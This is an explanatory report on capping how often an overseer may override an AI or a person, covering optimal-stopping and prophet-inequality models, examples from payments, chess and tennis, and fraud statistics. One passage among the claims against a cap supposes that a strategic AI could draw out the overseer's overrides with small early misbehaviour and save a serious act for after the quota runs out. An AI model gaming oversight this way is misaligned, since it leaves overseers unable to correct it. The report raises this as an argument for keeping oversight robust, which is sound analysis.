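# Intervention Quotas in AI Oversight: The Case For and Against Capping Override Rights

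## What an intervention quota is and what it is meant to solve

An intervention quota is a fixed limit on how many times an overseer may change, reverse or halt another party's decisions in a given period. The overseer may be a person watching an AI system, or software watching a person or another AI system. After using up the quota, the overseer cannot intervene again until the period ends or somebody grants more interventions. Tennis and baseball have used a similar limit, under which players may contest officials' calls but lose the right after a few failed attempts. Applying the idea to automated decisions is newer and, so far, mostly theoretical.

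Overseers miss errors, and they also "correct" decisions that were right. An unlimited right to intervene does nothing to discourage these needless corrections. An intervention quota allows each overseer only a few interventions, in the hope that they will save them for the cases that deserve them.

### Terms and a running example

Writers on AI oversight use "intervention" loosely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), a framework for human oversight, counts correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system as interventions. A quota needs something countable, so it is more useful to define an intervention narrowly, as any act by which an overseer replaces, reverses or halts a decision made by someone or something else. Flagging a case to a colleague doesn't count, because the decision stands until the colleague acts.

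An override is an intervention that changes one decision and leaves the system running, whereas a system-level stop halts the whole system. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, similarly distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention, which is a temporary exception after which the automation resumes. In one of Herrmann's examples, a driver pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children walk past, then lets the car finish. Herrmann adds that if people routinely have to intervene, it makes more sense to replace or reconfigure the system than to keep correcting it. On that view, if an overseer uses up a quota early every month, the system probably needs fixing.

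An overseer who has run out of overrides but can still stop the system has a way to prevent a disaster, although stopping it also means losing its good decisions. If stops count against the quota too, the overseer may have no way to prevent one.

Suppose a bank's automated payments system makes 1,000 decisions a month, releasing some payments and blocking others. An analyst oversees it and may reverse five decisions a month. This is a pay-per-use quota, because every reversal counts towards the five, whether or not it was right. Under a loss-on-failure quota, like the one for player challenges in tennis, only reversals that proved wrong would count.

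Five in 1,000 is half a per cent, but a quota of five differs from a rate limit of half a per cent. A rate limit caps the average share of decisions that the overseer may override. Under one, the analyst could reverse no decisions in a quiet month and ten in a bad one, as long as the average stayed within the limit.

### Who oversees whom

The simplest arrangement limits human control over an AI system by capping how many times a person can override it, as with the bank analyst.

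Software can hold the quota too. An automated monitor might be allowed to reverse five decisions a month made by the payments system, or by human clerks who do the same job. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) studies a simple case of one program intervening on another. A championship-strength chess engine watches a much weaker engine play and may dictate its move up to a fixed number of times per game. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a monitor over a machine-learning model whose data change over time. The monitor can request a fixed total of labels (correct answers used to check the model), and after it retrains the model or rolls it back to an earlier version, it must wait a set period before repeating that action. It has to wait because retraining takes time and a new deployment needs approval.

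*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess assistant that oversees a human player and may override the player's moves within a budget. The budget is either a single intervention per game or a rate limit, which caps the expected fraction of moves that the assistant may change.

Another arrangement gives a few interventions to an AI system that has a job other than monitoring, and the system decides when to use them. A bank's AI assistant might help clerks with paperwork and also be able to hold up to five of their approved payments a month. The chess assistant comes close to this, since its software decides when to step in without the player asking. A cap here limits a machine's power over people, so somebody who wants to keep humans in charge could favour a tight quota for the bank's assistant and oppose any quota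 for the analyst.

### The overseer's two errors

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from the study of perception, in which the overseer gathers uncertain cues until they seem strong enough to justify acting. The overseer can err by letting a bad decision stand or by reversing a good one. An overseer who acts on weaker cues lets fewer bad decisions stand but reverses more good ones.

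Invented figures for the payments example illustrate how a cap affects this tradeoff. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong. Without a cap, a hasty analyst reverses 40 decisions, of which 16 were wrong and 24 were right, while a careful analyst reverses 18, of which 16 were wrong and 2 were right. With a cap of five, each analyst reverses only the decisions that look most suspect. Four of the hasty analyst's five reversals then correct errors, as do all five of the careful analyst's.

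| | Bad decisions left standing | Good decisions reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hasty analyst, no cap | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Hasty analyst, five overrides | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Careful analyst, no cap | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Careful analyst, five overrides | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Without a cap, the hasty analyst does more harm than good, but with one, the results are slightly better than having no overseer. But under the careful analyst, the same cap more than doubles the number of errors that remain.

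Even for the hasty analyst, the gain depends on being able to tell strong suspicions from weak ones. If the five reversals were drawn at random from the original 40, about two would be right and three wrong, and the month would end with 21 errors, one more than with no overseer.

Counting errors also assumes that they cost the same, which they rarely do. Write $p$ for the probability that a decision is wrong, $c_m$ for the cost of letting a bad decision stand and $c_r$ for the cost of reversing a good one. Leaving the quota aside, an override is worth making when $p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_r$, or

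$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_m + c_r}.$$

If leaving a bad decision standing is as harmful as reversing a good one, the overseer should intervene when the probability that a decision is bad is above 50 per cent. If it is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and most of the reversals may well be mistakes. With that weighting, the cap makes the hasty analyst's results worse. Counting each good decision reversed as one unit of harm, the month's errors total 4 × 9 + 24 = 60 units without the cap and 16 × 9 + 1 = 145 with it.

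If an overseer estimates $p$ correctly and follows this rule, a cap can only reduce accuracy, because every override it prevents would have been worthwhile. Quotas can therefore improve decisions only if the overseer misjudges when to override and would misjudge less with fewer overrides available. Otherwise, the case for a quota must rest on something other than accuracy, such as the overseer's workload or the independence of the person overseen.

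### The claims on each side

Four claims favour a cap.

- Attention is scarce, and a cap stops the overseer from spreading it too thinly.
- Many overrides are wrong, so fewer of them would mean fewer new errors.
- Scarcity forces the overseer to rank cases and act on the worst.
- The overseen party keeps its autonomy, since most of its decisions are safe from interference.

The premise about attention is sound. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long stretches, and Herrmann expects users of many automated processes to have neither the time nor the capacity to oversee each one in detail. But capping overrides doesn't limit how much the analyst has to monitor, since finding the worst five decisions may mean reading all 1,000.

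*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, separates watching from intervening in a simulated overseer. The overseer starts by watching half the episodes. As clean episodes build up its trust in a family of cases, it watches fewer, down to one in 20. After an intervention, its trust falls to zero and it watches every one. The study measures the overseer's burden as $(W + cI)/N$, where $W$ is the number of episodes watched, $I$ the number of interventions, $N$ the number of episodes and $c$ the weight given to each intervention, set at 2. By this formula, if the analyst in the payments example reads everything, forty reversals give a burden of 1.08 and five give 1.01, so the quota saves about 6 per cent of the work. To save much more, the analyst would have to read fewer decisions, and might then miss the ones most worth reversing.

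There is evidence that overrides can make predictions worse. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under US federal supervision after conviction, each with a score for the risk of reoffending. Probation officers overrode the resulting risk level in 10.6 per cent of cases, nearly always to raise it, and the adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the originals. Roughly half of the overrides followed standing policies, mainly one for people convicted of sex offences, so individual misjudgement explains only part of the result. But the officers' discretionary overrides also made prediction worse.

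Keren's chess games suggest that choosing when to intervene can matter a lot. A weak engine, playing White against an equally weak opponent, averaged 0.585 points per game when a strong engine stepped in at up to five random moves. It averaged 0.656 with a single intervention, made only when the expected gain passed a tuned threshold. These results don't show that a cap makes a person choose well, because Keren's program had a numerical estimate of every position and a bank analyst has no such estimate to work from.

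Narayanan and colleagues list reduced autonomy among the reasons why interventions may be undesirable, along with the mental load on the player and the constraints of system design. The autonomy concern is strongest when the overseen party is a person. It is much weaker for software such as a payments system, which, at least on ordinary assumptions, has no comparable interest in being left alone.

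Three claims tell against a cap.

- Errors beyond the cap stand, even when the overseer has seen them and knows how to fix them.
- The quota may be empty in a crisis.
- A strategic system, meaning one that pursues aims of its own and adapts to its overseer, can wait until the quota has run out.

As the table above shows, when errors exceed the cap, the careful analyst leaves 15 bad decisions in place instead of four. The crisis objection is stronger for automated systems than for human clerks, because software repeats its mistakes. If a faulty update on the twentieth of the month makes the payments system release 100 fraudulent transfers, an analyst who has used all five reversals on minor cases can reverse none of them, and one who has kept all five can reverse only five. A strategic system could cause the same problem without a fault, by behaving badly in small ways early in the month to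 draw out the overrides and saving the serious act for later. It would have to find out or infer how many interventions remain, and this worry applies more to capable AI agents than to a scoring formula.

### Existing rules and the kinds of evidence

No known law or published proposal sets a hard numerical cap on how often a person may override an AI system. The EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The governance case for quotas therefore rests on models and analogies.

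Some older scoring tools have soft limits on overrides, which don't remove anyone's right to override the next case. Cohen and colleagues report that developers of such tools suggest overriding at most 10 per cent of assessments, and perhaps no more than 2 to 3 per cent. A draft of the Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy* calls for further investigation when overrides exceed 10 per cent of cases; a first version put the figure at 20 per cent. These limits seem to have little scientific basis. Cohen and colleagues found only the developers' suggestions to cite, and called for research into the ideal rate. At the bank, 10 per cent of decisions would be 100 reversals a month, 20 times the analyst's quota.

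The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, warns its examiners about high volumes of overrides but does not give a numerical limit. Its *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, likens a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score, the score below which a bank refuses credit. It also accepts that override rates may rise temporarily for good business reasons, such as a move to a new scoring system.

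Cohen and colleagues argue against banning overrides outright, despite their findings. Officers who could no longer override might supervise people more intensively than the score warranted, or manipulate the scores to get the result they wanted. A very tight quota could have the same effect, and recorded overrides would then fall while officers continued the practice unofficially.

Recent designs for AI agents limit things other than the number of human interventions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on software that governs robots, sorts human authority into approving actions in advance, approving only the risky ones, pausing or stopping the robot at any time, taking direct control, and reviewing afterwards. It does not cap how often people may use these powers. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) does propose a numerical budget, for military AI agents, but it applies to the agent's actions.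 Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard its consequences are to undo, the agent keeps a running total, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent needs fresh human authorisation. This returns the decision to a person, whereas an analyst who has used up an intervention quota can no longer intervene.

No hard cap on overrides of AI is in force, so researchers can't compare organisations that ration overrides with organisations that don't. They have to rely on mathematical models and experiments instead. They can use models to calculate when a well-informed overseer should use a scarce intervention, and whether a cap could help at all, but the answers depend on assumptions about what the overseer knows. In experiments, they can vary the cap and hold everything else constant. However, many experiments use games or simulations where a computer can score every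 decision, which is rarely possible in a bank or a hospital.

Workplace records, like the probation data, cover many decisions with real stakes. But the staff usually had no hard cap on overrides, so we can learn much more from these records about the quality of overrides than about how a quota would change it. Sport has real quotas, and cameras settle most disputed calls within seconds, but a line judge has no reason to save up bad calls until the players run out of challenges. Legal texts show which powers of intervention lawmakers insist on keeping, but not how well those powers prevent harm.

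## When to spend a limited intervention: optimal-stopping models

An overseer with a quota has to decide on each case before seeing the ones that follow. If the bank analyst reverses a doubtful payment on the third of the month, only four reversals remain for the next four weeks. Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that studies such choices, where options arrive one at a time and the chooser cannot return to an earlier one. Narayanan and colleagues note that timing a single override in an unfolding chess game is a standard problem of this type. Solving it gives the best result a well-informed overseer could achieve with a quota, and therefore shows how much is lost by having the quota.

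### The reserve value of an intervention

Let $X$ be the expected gain from intervening in the current case, allowing for the chance that the intervention is a mistake. With the costs used for the payments system, $X = p\,c_m - (1-p)\,c_r$. When $X$ is negative, the overseer does not intervene, so the case counts as zero.

Suppose that $k$ interventions and $t$ opportunities remain, counting the current case, and that the quota is pay-per-use. Write $V(k,t)$ for the total gain the overseer can expect from here on by choosing as well as possible. Intervening yields $X$ now and leaves $k-1$ interventions for the other $t-1$ cases. Waiting yields nothing now and leaves all $k$ for those same cases. So the overseer should intervene when

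$$X > V(k,t-1) - V(k-1,t-1).$$

The difference on the right is the reserve value, the expected future benefit of having one more intervention left. Under a quota that counts only the interventions used, the reserve value is also the threshold for intervening.

The threshold rises with the number of opportunities left, because a longer run of cases is more likely to contain a better use for the intervention. It falls with the number of interventions left, because an overseer with only one saves it for the best case still to come, while an overseer with five would use the fifth on roughly the fifth-best case.

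To find the values of $V$, start at the end of the period and work backwards:

$$V(k,t) = E\big[\max\{X + V(k-1,t-1),\; V(k,t-1)\}\big], \qquad V(0,t) = V(k,0) = 0.$$

The statistician Petruccelli credits Moser (1956) and Guttman (1960) with the solution for a single choice. Researchers now commonly use the version with several choices to study pricing. *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (Kong and Murthy, 2026) applies it to a seller with $k$ items and a queue of $n$ buyers, where the threshold is the price the seller quotes to the next buyer.

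### A worked example

Suppose there are five opportunities, each with a gain drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An overseer with one intervention and one opportunity left should intervene, for an expected gain of 0.5. With two opportunities left, the overseer should intervene in the first only if its gain exceeds 0.5. This happens half the time, with an average gain of 0.75. Otherwise the overseer waits and expects 0.5, so $V(1,2) = 0.625$. Continuing backwards gives 0.695 for three opportunities, 0.742 for four and 0.775 for five.

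The same steps work for larger quotas. If $r$ is the reserve value, the current gain exceeds it with probability $1-r$, and by $(1-r)/2$ on average, so for evenly spread gains

$$V(k,t) = V(k,t-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)^2, \qquad r = V(k,t-1) - V(k-1,t-1).$$

For two interventions and five opportunities, $V(2,4) = 1.320$ and $V(1,4) = 0.742$. The first threshold is therefore 0.58, and the expected total is $1.320 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.42)^2$, or about 1.41. The full set of thresholds looks like this:

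| Interventions left | 5 opportunities left | 4 left | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once there are as many interventions left as opportunities, the threshold is zero because saving one has no benefit. The expected totals show how much careful timing adds over using the quota on the first opportunities, and how close it comes to the result with perfect foresight.

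| Quota | Spent on the first cases | Best thresholds | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 5 (no effective cap) | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Each extra intervention adds less benefit than the one before, from 0.78 for the first to 0.22 for the fifth. A quota of two therefore gives the overseer 56 per cent of the benefit of five interventions with 40 per cent of the interventions.

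Suppose 20 of the bank's 1,000 monthly decisions look suspect enough to be worth reversing, again with gains spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst with five reversals should start with a threshold of 0.72 and can expect a total gain of 4.13. Knowing every gain in advance would raise the expected total to 4.29, while reversing the first five suspect decisions would yield 2.5. Good timing achieves most of what five reversals can, but the bank still loses more than half of the 10 it could expect without a cap.

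A simpler rule, which needs no recursion, is to intervene if the current case is in the top fraction $j/t$ of the distribution of gains, where $j$ is the number of interventions left and $t$ is the number of cases left. In the bank example, this gives a first threshold of 0.75, close to the exact 0.72. Kong and Murthy call this rule the certainty-equivalent heuristic and find that it does poorly when the quota is small and the gains are very uneven. With many cases and a single intervention, it can achieve as little as half the gain possible with foresight. With ten interventions, the worst case is 91 per cent of that gain.

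All of these figures depend on conditions that a real overseer may not meet. The overseer must know the distribution of gains and the number of cases to come, and usually has to estimate both from past records, much as Keren tuned the threshold of a chess program. Decisions must also be final. An analyst who could hold all the suspect payments until the end of the month and then reverse the worst five would reach the foresight figure, though the delay would annoy customers.

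The recursion also leaves out any effect one intervention has on the next. In chess, an override changes the position, and the value of the new position depends on how many overrides are still to come. Narayanan and colleagues therefore value each override as if the human would play the rest of the game alone. They consider this approximation reasonable when overrides are rare.

### When only failed interventions use up the quota

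Under a loss-on-failure quota, the overseer risks an intervention without necessarily spending it. Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012), in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, worked out the decision for tennis challenges. Let $q$ be the player's probability of being right, $G$ the gain from overturning the call and $L$ the reserve value of a challenge. A success brings $G$ and a failure costs $L$, so the player should challenge when

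$$qG > (1-q)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even confidence. Both $G$ and $L$ are differences in the player's chance of winning the match. If overturning a call would raise this chance by 4 percentage points and losing a challenge would lower it by 1 percentage point, the player should challenge whenever their confidence exceeds 20 per cent. If overturning the call would raise the chance by only 1 percentage point, the break-even confidence is 50 per cent.

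If a successful challenge also used up a unit, the condition would be $qG > L$, and the same two calls would need 25 and 100 per cent confidence. Under that rule, no degree of confidence justifies a challenge when a unit in reserve is worth more than the gain at stake, but a challenge can still be reasonable if the player keeps the unit after a success.

Abramitzky and colleagues find that $L$ behaves like the reserve value in the recursion, falling with the number of challenges remaining and rising with the number of points left in the set. On the last point of a set, $L$ is close to zero because unused challenges do not carry over. Players on court have to estimate $q$ and $L$ intuitively.

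A failed challenge in tennis leaves the score as it was, but reversing a good payment does damage of its own. Adding that cost, $c_r$, to the price of failure gives a break-even confidence of

$$\frac{L + c_r}{G + L + c_r}.$$

If $L$ is zero and $G$ equals $c_m$, the cost of letting a bad decision stand, this is the ordinary threshold for an overseer without a quota. That threshold was 10 per cent with $c_m = 9$ and $c_r = 1$. It rises to 25 per cent if the analyst also stands to lose a reversal worth 2.

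### Guarantees when the overseer knows less

An overseer who can't run the recursion may still want a worst-case guarantee. A prophet inequality guarantees that some rule earns at least a given share of what a "prophet" would earn by seeing every gain in advance and picking the best ones. The guarantee holds whatever the distributions of the gains, which may differ from case to case. The overseer knows these distributions in advance, but not the gains themselves.

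An overseer with a single intervention can guarantee at most half the expected gain of a prophet who sees every case in advance, and this bound is achievable. Suppose the first case offers a certain gain of 1, and the second offers a gain of 100 with probability 1 per cent and otherwise 0. The overseer expects 1 from either case. The prophet takes the 100 when it comes and the 1 when it doesn't, and so expects 1.99. Making the second case's gain larger and rarer, while keeping its expected value at 1, brings the ratio arbitrarily close to one half.

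Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved that one fixed threshold is enough to secure that half. The threshold is the median of the largest gain, the value $m$ that the best case has an even chance of exceeding. A short argument shows why it works for continuous distributions. With probability one half, some case exceeds $m$ and the overseer collects at least $m$, which contributes $m/2$. The overseer also collects the excess over $m$. For any particular case, the chance that the intervention is still unspent when it arrives is at least one half, because half the time nothing in the whole period exceeds $m$. So the total is at least

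$$\tfrac{1}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i E\big[(X_i - m)^+\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}E\big[\max_i X_i\big],$$

where $(X_i - m)^+$ is the excess of case $i$ over $m$, or zero if there is none. The guarantee covers the worst distributions, and on ordinary ones the rule does better. In the example with five even gains, the median of the largest is 0.87. An overseer who holds out for that, and takes the last case if nothing reaches it, expects 0.69, against 0.78 from the best changing thresholds.

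*Bayesian Combinatorial Auctions* (Alaei, 2011) proves a guarantee of at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{k+3}$ for $k$ choices. The rule again has a single threshold, set so that the expected number of cases above it is $k$. In some periods more than $k$ cases will exceed it, and an overseer who acted on all of them would run out of interventions early. The rule therefore skips some cases above the threshold at random, so that a late case has the same chance of getting an intervention as an early one. The cases can come in any order, but that order must be fixed in advance, so the guarantee no longer holds if the overseen party can rearrange its behaviour in response to what the overseer has done.

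Alaei's formula gives 65 per cent for a quota of five. *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2021) raised this to 74 per cent and proved that this is the best possible against a slightly more demanding benchmark than the prophet.

If every case comes from the same distribution, the overseer can do much better. Kong and Murthy calculate the lowest share of the perfect-foresight gain that the optimal thresholds achieve as the number of cases grows large. It is 78 per cent for one choice, 92 per cent for five and 99.6 per cent for 200. These lowest shares occur with heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few rare gains are far larger than the rest. For gains with an upper limit, such as the evenly spread ones above, the shortfall shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows.

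In the secretary problem, the overseer doesn't even know how large gains tend to be. It is named after an employer who interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. If an adversary chooses both the gains and their order, no strategy works much better than picking a case at random. *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) explains how much better the overseer can do if the adversary still chooses the gains but the cases arrive in random order. The overseer should watch the first 37 per cent of cases (a fraction $1/e$) without intervening, and then intervene in the first case that offers a larger gain than all the earlier ones.

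The figure of 37 per cent comes from a short calculation. If the overseer skips the first $m$ of $n$ cases, the rule finds the best case when that case comes at some later position $i$ and the best of the $i-1$ cases before it was among those skipped. The probability of success is

$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{m}{i-1} \;\approx\; \frac{m}{n}\ln\frac{n}{m},$$

which is greatest at $m/n = 1/e$, where it also equals $1/e$. No rule does better for large $n$. With only five cases, the overseer should skip two and has a 43 per cent chance of catching the best. In the example with even gains, an overseer who does this, and uses an unspent intervention on the last case, averages 0.63. Not knowing the distribution therefore costs about 0.15 of the 0.78 that was available.

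Kleinberg (2005) extended the problem to $k$ choices. According to *Optimal k-Secretary with Logarithmic Memory* (Qiao and Zhang, 2025), Kleinberg's algorithm loses a share of the total achievable with foresight. That share shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and no algorithm can make it shrink faster. The constant matters for small quotas. *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem* (Albers and Ladewig, 2021) gives Kleinberg's guarantee as $1 - 5/\sqrt{k}$, which is below zero for any quota under 25 and reaches one half at a quota of 100.

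At a quota of five, a cruder rule from Albers and Ladewig guarantees more. The overseer watches an initial sample of the cases, takes the fifth-best as the threshold, and intervenes in the first five later cases that beat it. *Knapsack Secretary is not $1/e$-Competitive* (2026) gives a formula for the rule's performance. If the sample is a little under half of all cases, the rule achieves at least 41 per cent of the foresight total.

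| What the overseer knows | Guaranteed share, quota of 1 | Guaranteed share, quota of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution for all of a large number of cases | 78% | 92% |
| A separate distribution for each case, in any order fixed in advance | 50% | 74% |
| Only that the cases arrive in random order | 37% | 41% |

Watching for nearly half the month without correcting anything is a serious drawback, and random order is a strong assumption. If a faulty update arrives on the twentieth, the analyst can learn little about the last week from the first three. Records from earlier months could replace the watching period. Gupta and Singla point out that guarantees for such two-phase rules can hold even when an adversary chooses the order, provided that the overseer already has samples from the right distribution. Earlier records might stop meeting that condition as soon as a new version of the payments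 system is introduced.

In all three settings the loss shrinks as the quota grows, mainly because random variation averages out. If an overseer sets a threshold that $k$ cases should exceed on average, the actual number will typically differ from $k$ by about $\sqrt{k}$. That is two cases, or half the quota, for a quota of four, but ten cases, or a tenth of the quota, for a quota of 100. When too many cases exceed the threshold, the overseer runs out of interventions early and misses later cases that merit one. When too few do, some interventions go unused.

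An overseer who adjusts the threshold over time can correct for part of this. In Kong and Murthy's setting, with a quota of 100, the worst-case loss is about 4 per cent with a fixed threshold and 0.7 per cent with the best changing thresholds. In the secretary problem, the overseer has to estimate the threshold from a sample of cases. This estimate also improves as the quota $k$ grows, because more of the cases worth catching appear in the sample. Good information about the cases therefore helps an overseer most when the quota is very small.

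### Holding some interventions back for serious cases

Airlines face a similar problem when cheap bookings come in before expensive ones. Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published a rule for it in *Forecasting and Control of Passenger Bookings* (1972). Suppose a seat sells for $f_1$ at the low fare now or $f_2$ at the full fare later, and let $D$ be the uncertain number of full-fare passengers. The airline should hold back a $y$-th seat for them as long as

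$$f_2 \cdot \Pr(D \ge y) > f_1.$$

The left-hand side is the reserve value of the $y$-th seat, the full fare times the chance that enough passengers come to fill it.

The rule also applies to an overseer who expects minor errors early and serious ones late. Suppose the bank analyst gains 1 from reversing a minor error and 5 from reversing a serious one, and expects an average of two serious errors, occurring independently, in the rest of the month. The chance of at least three is 32 per cent, so the third reversal held back is worth $5 \times 0.32 = 1.6$, more than the gain from reversing a minor error. The chance of at least four is 14 per cent, so the fourth is worth only 0.7. The analyst should keep three reversals for serious errors and use up to two on minor ones. If a serious error mattered 20 times as much as a minor one, even the fifth reversal would be worth slightly more than 1,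 and the analyst should let every minor error stand.

Serious errors in software often come in bursts, and it then makes little sense to save only part of the quota. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a faulty update that causes 100 fraudulent transfers, and no other source of serious errors. The analyst will need either no overrides or far more than the five available. Saving any one of the five is therefore worth 5 per cent of the gain from stopping one transfer. The analyst should save all five if that is more than the gain from reversing a minor error, and none if it is less. A system-level stop kept outside the quota protects the bank from bursts much better than any reserve of overrides.

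### Unknown end dates and changing stakes

So far the overseer has known how many cases remain. If the period might end at any time, a saved intervention may never find a use, and its reserve value falls. Suppose that after each case the period continues with probability $\beta$. The future then looks the same at every step, so the threshold for a single intervention stays constant. For gains spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is

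$$L = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-\beta^2}}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.8$ the overseer expects five cases in total, as in the earlier example, but the threshold stays at 0.50, whereas in that example it started at 0.74. The expected gain drops from 0.78 to 0.63, and one period in six ends with the intervention unused.

The continuation probability has the same effect as a discount factor, the weight a decision-maker gives to benefits one step later. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI assistants that offer help unasked, note that a higher discount factor gives more weight to the value of waiting. They add that the number means little without knowing how much real time a step represents. A continuation probability of 0.99 has a very different meaning if each step is a payment than if each step is a day.

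Tennis has no fixed end either, because a game at deuce can go on indefinitely. Abramitzky and colleagues therefore guessed a challenge strategy, calculated the values it would produce, found the best strategy for those values, and repeated the last two steps until the answers stopped changing.

Intervening becomes more attractive when the current case offers a higher gain, and less attractive when later cases do, because they raise the reserve value. In the five-case example with one intervention, suppose the gains in the last two cases are instead spread between 0 and 2. Saving the intervention for those two cases then has an expected gain of 1.25, which is more than any of the first three cases can offer, so the overseer should let those three pass.

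An overseer who doesn't anticipate the rise and keeps the original thresholds will use the intervention on one of the first three cases about two-thirds of the time. Even if the overseer notices the change at the fourth case, the overall expected value is only 0.98, a loss of 0.27. Waiting for a rise that never happens lowers the expected value by 0.15.

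## How the rules of a quota decide which errors get corrected

Even an overseer who never misjudges a case will correct different errors under different quota rules. For example, a cap on overrides leaves different errors uncorrected than a cap on failed overrides does.

### Large errors and small ones

Suppose the bank's payments system makes 40 errors a month, of which four cost 100 each and 36 cost 5 each. The total loss is 580. An analyst with five pay-per-use overrides, who can spot every error and knows its cost, reverses the four large errors and one small one. This prevents 405 of the loss, or about 70 per cent, but corrects only 12.5 per cent of the errors.

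The analyst does this well because a few errors account for most of the loss. If all 40 errors caused equal losses, five overrides would remove only 12.5 per cent of the total. An analyst who could spot errors but not judge their size would do no better on average. Doubling the quota to ten would raise the share of the loss removed from 70 to only 74 per cent, because each extra override would correct an error that causes a loss of 5.

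The 35 remaining small errors cost 175 in total. Unless the bank compensates its customers, they bear this loss, and the result for each of them is the same as if there had been no overseer.

Fraud in the UK has a similar pattern. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers scams in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. In 2025, 71 per cent of cases were purchase scams, where the victim pays for goods that never arrive. They cost £671 on average and made up a fifth of the money lost. Investment scams were less than a tenth as common but averaged almost £15,000 each and made up 38 per cent of losses. A reviewer who could block only a few payments and chose the largest would let nearly all the purchase scams through.

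Compensation can move the cost of small errors from customers to the bank. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of such scams. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the money lost in cases the scheme covers. Firms may still make victims who are not vulnerable bear the first £50 or £100, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. An excess of £100 is 15 per cent of the average loss in a purchase scam and less than 1 per cent of the average loss in an investment scam. Even so, purchase-scam victims recovered 78 per cent of their losses in 2025, while investment-scam victims recovered 48 per cent. One likely reason is that the scheme excludes international and cryptocurrency payments and caps reimbursement at £85,000.

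Paying for errors also gives a firm a reason to prevent them. Research described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) found that the reimbursement scheme strengthened firms' incentives to invest in fraud prevention. If the bank had to refund the 175, it would have a similar reason to look for the cause of the small errors.

### Shared and separate pools

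The bank could also set aside some overrides for small errors. With three for large errors and two for small ones, the analyst removes 310 of the loss instead of 405. One more customer with a small loss gets help, but a large error goes uncorrected.

A one-way reserve avoids that drawback by letting the analyst use all five overrides on large errors but no more than two on small ones. This is like the airline rule that lets full-fare passengers take any seat. The reserve again removes 405. But only a separate pool guarantees help to customers with small losses. Under a one-way reserve, they might get none in a month with five large errors.

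Dividing a quota between overseers has a different drawback. Suppose two analysts handle separate groups of customers and have five overrides each. If seven large errors occur in the first analyst's group and one in the second's, the first can correct only five of the seven, while the second has four overrides left. With a shared pool of ten, they could correct all eight errors.

Baseball teams draw on the same pool of challenges when batting and fielding. *Challenge or Pass?*, a study of when teams should contest an umpire's ball and strike calls, therefore counts future opportunities in both roles when it calculates the value a team gives up by losing a challenge.

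### Quiet months and bad months

A monthly count is least useful when serious errors are unevenly spread over time. Suppose one month has one large error and another has seven, and each month also has 36 small errors. The table shows how much of the total loss of 1,160 a perfectly informed analyst can remove over the two months.

| Rule | Quiet month first | Bad month first |
|---|---|---|
| Five a month, unused overrides expire | 620 | 620 |
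| Five a month, unused overrides carry over | 810 | 620 |
| Rate limit averaging five a month over the two months | 810 | 810 |

With carry-over, the analyst can save overrides from a quiet month but cannot borrow from a later one. A rate limit allows both if it is averaged over a long enough period. It also allows more overrides as the number of decisions grows. If the bank's volume doubled to 2,000 decisions a month, a limit of half a per cent would allow ten overrides, while a fixed count would still allow five.

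Narayanan and colleagues keep their chess assistant within its rate limit by having it step in whenever the expected improvement exceeds a constant threshold, so equally serious mistakes get the same response regardless of when they occur. Under a monthly count, an analyst might rightly ignore an error on the third of the month and correct an equally serious one on the thirtieth, because an unused override is about to expire.

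Expiry can also encourage waste. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) studied US federal agencies, which generally lose any money they have not spent by the end of the year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and IT projects begun at year's end got substantially lower quality ratings. In their 2013 working paper, they report that the one agency allowed to keep unspent technology funds had neither a spike in spending nor a drop in quality.

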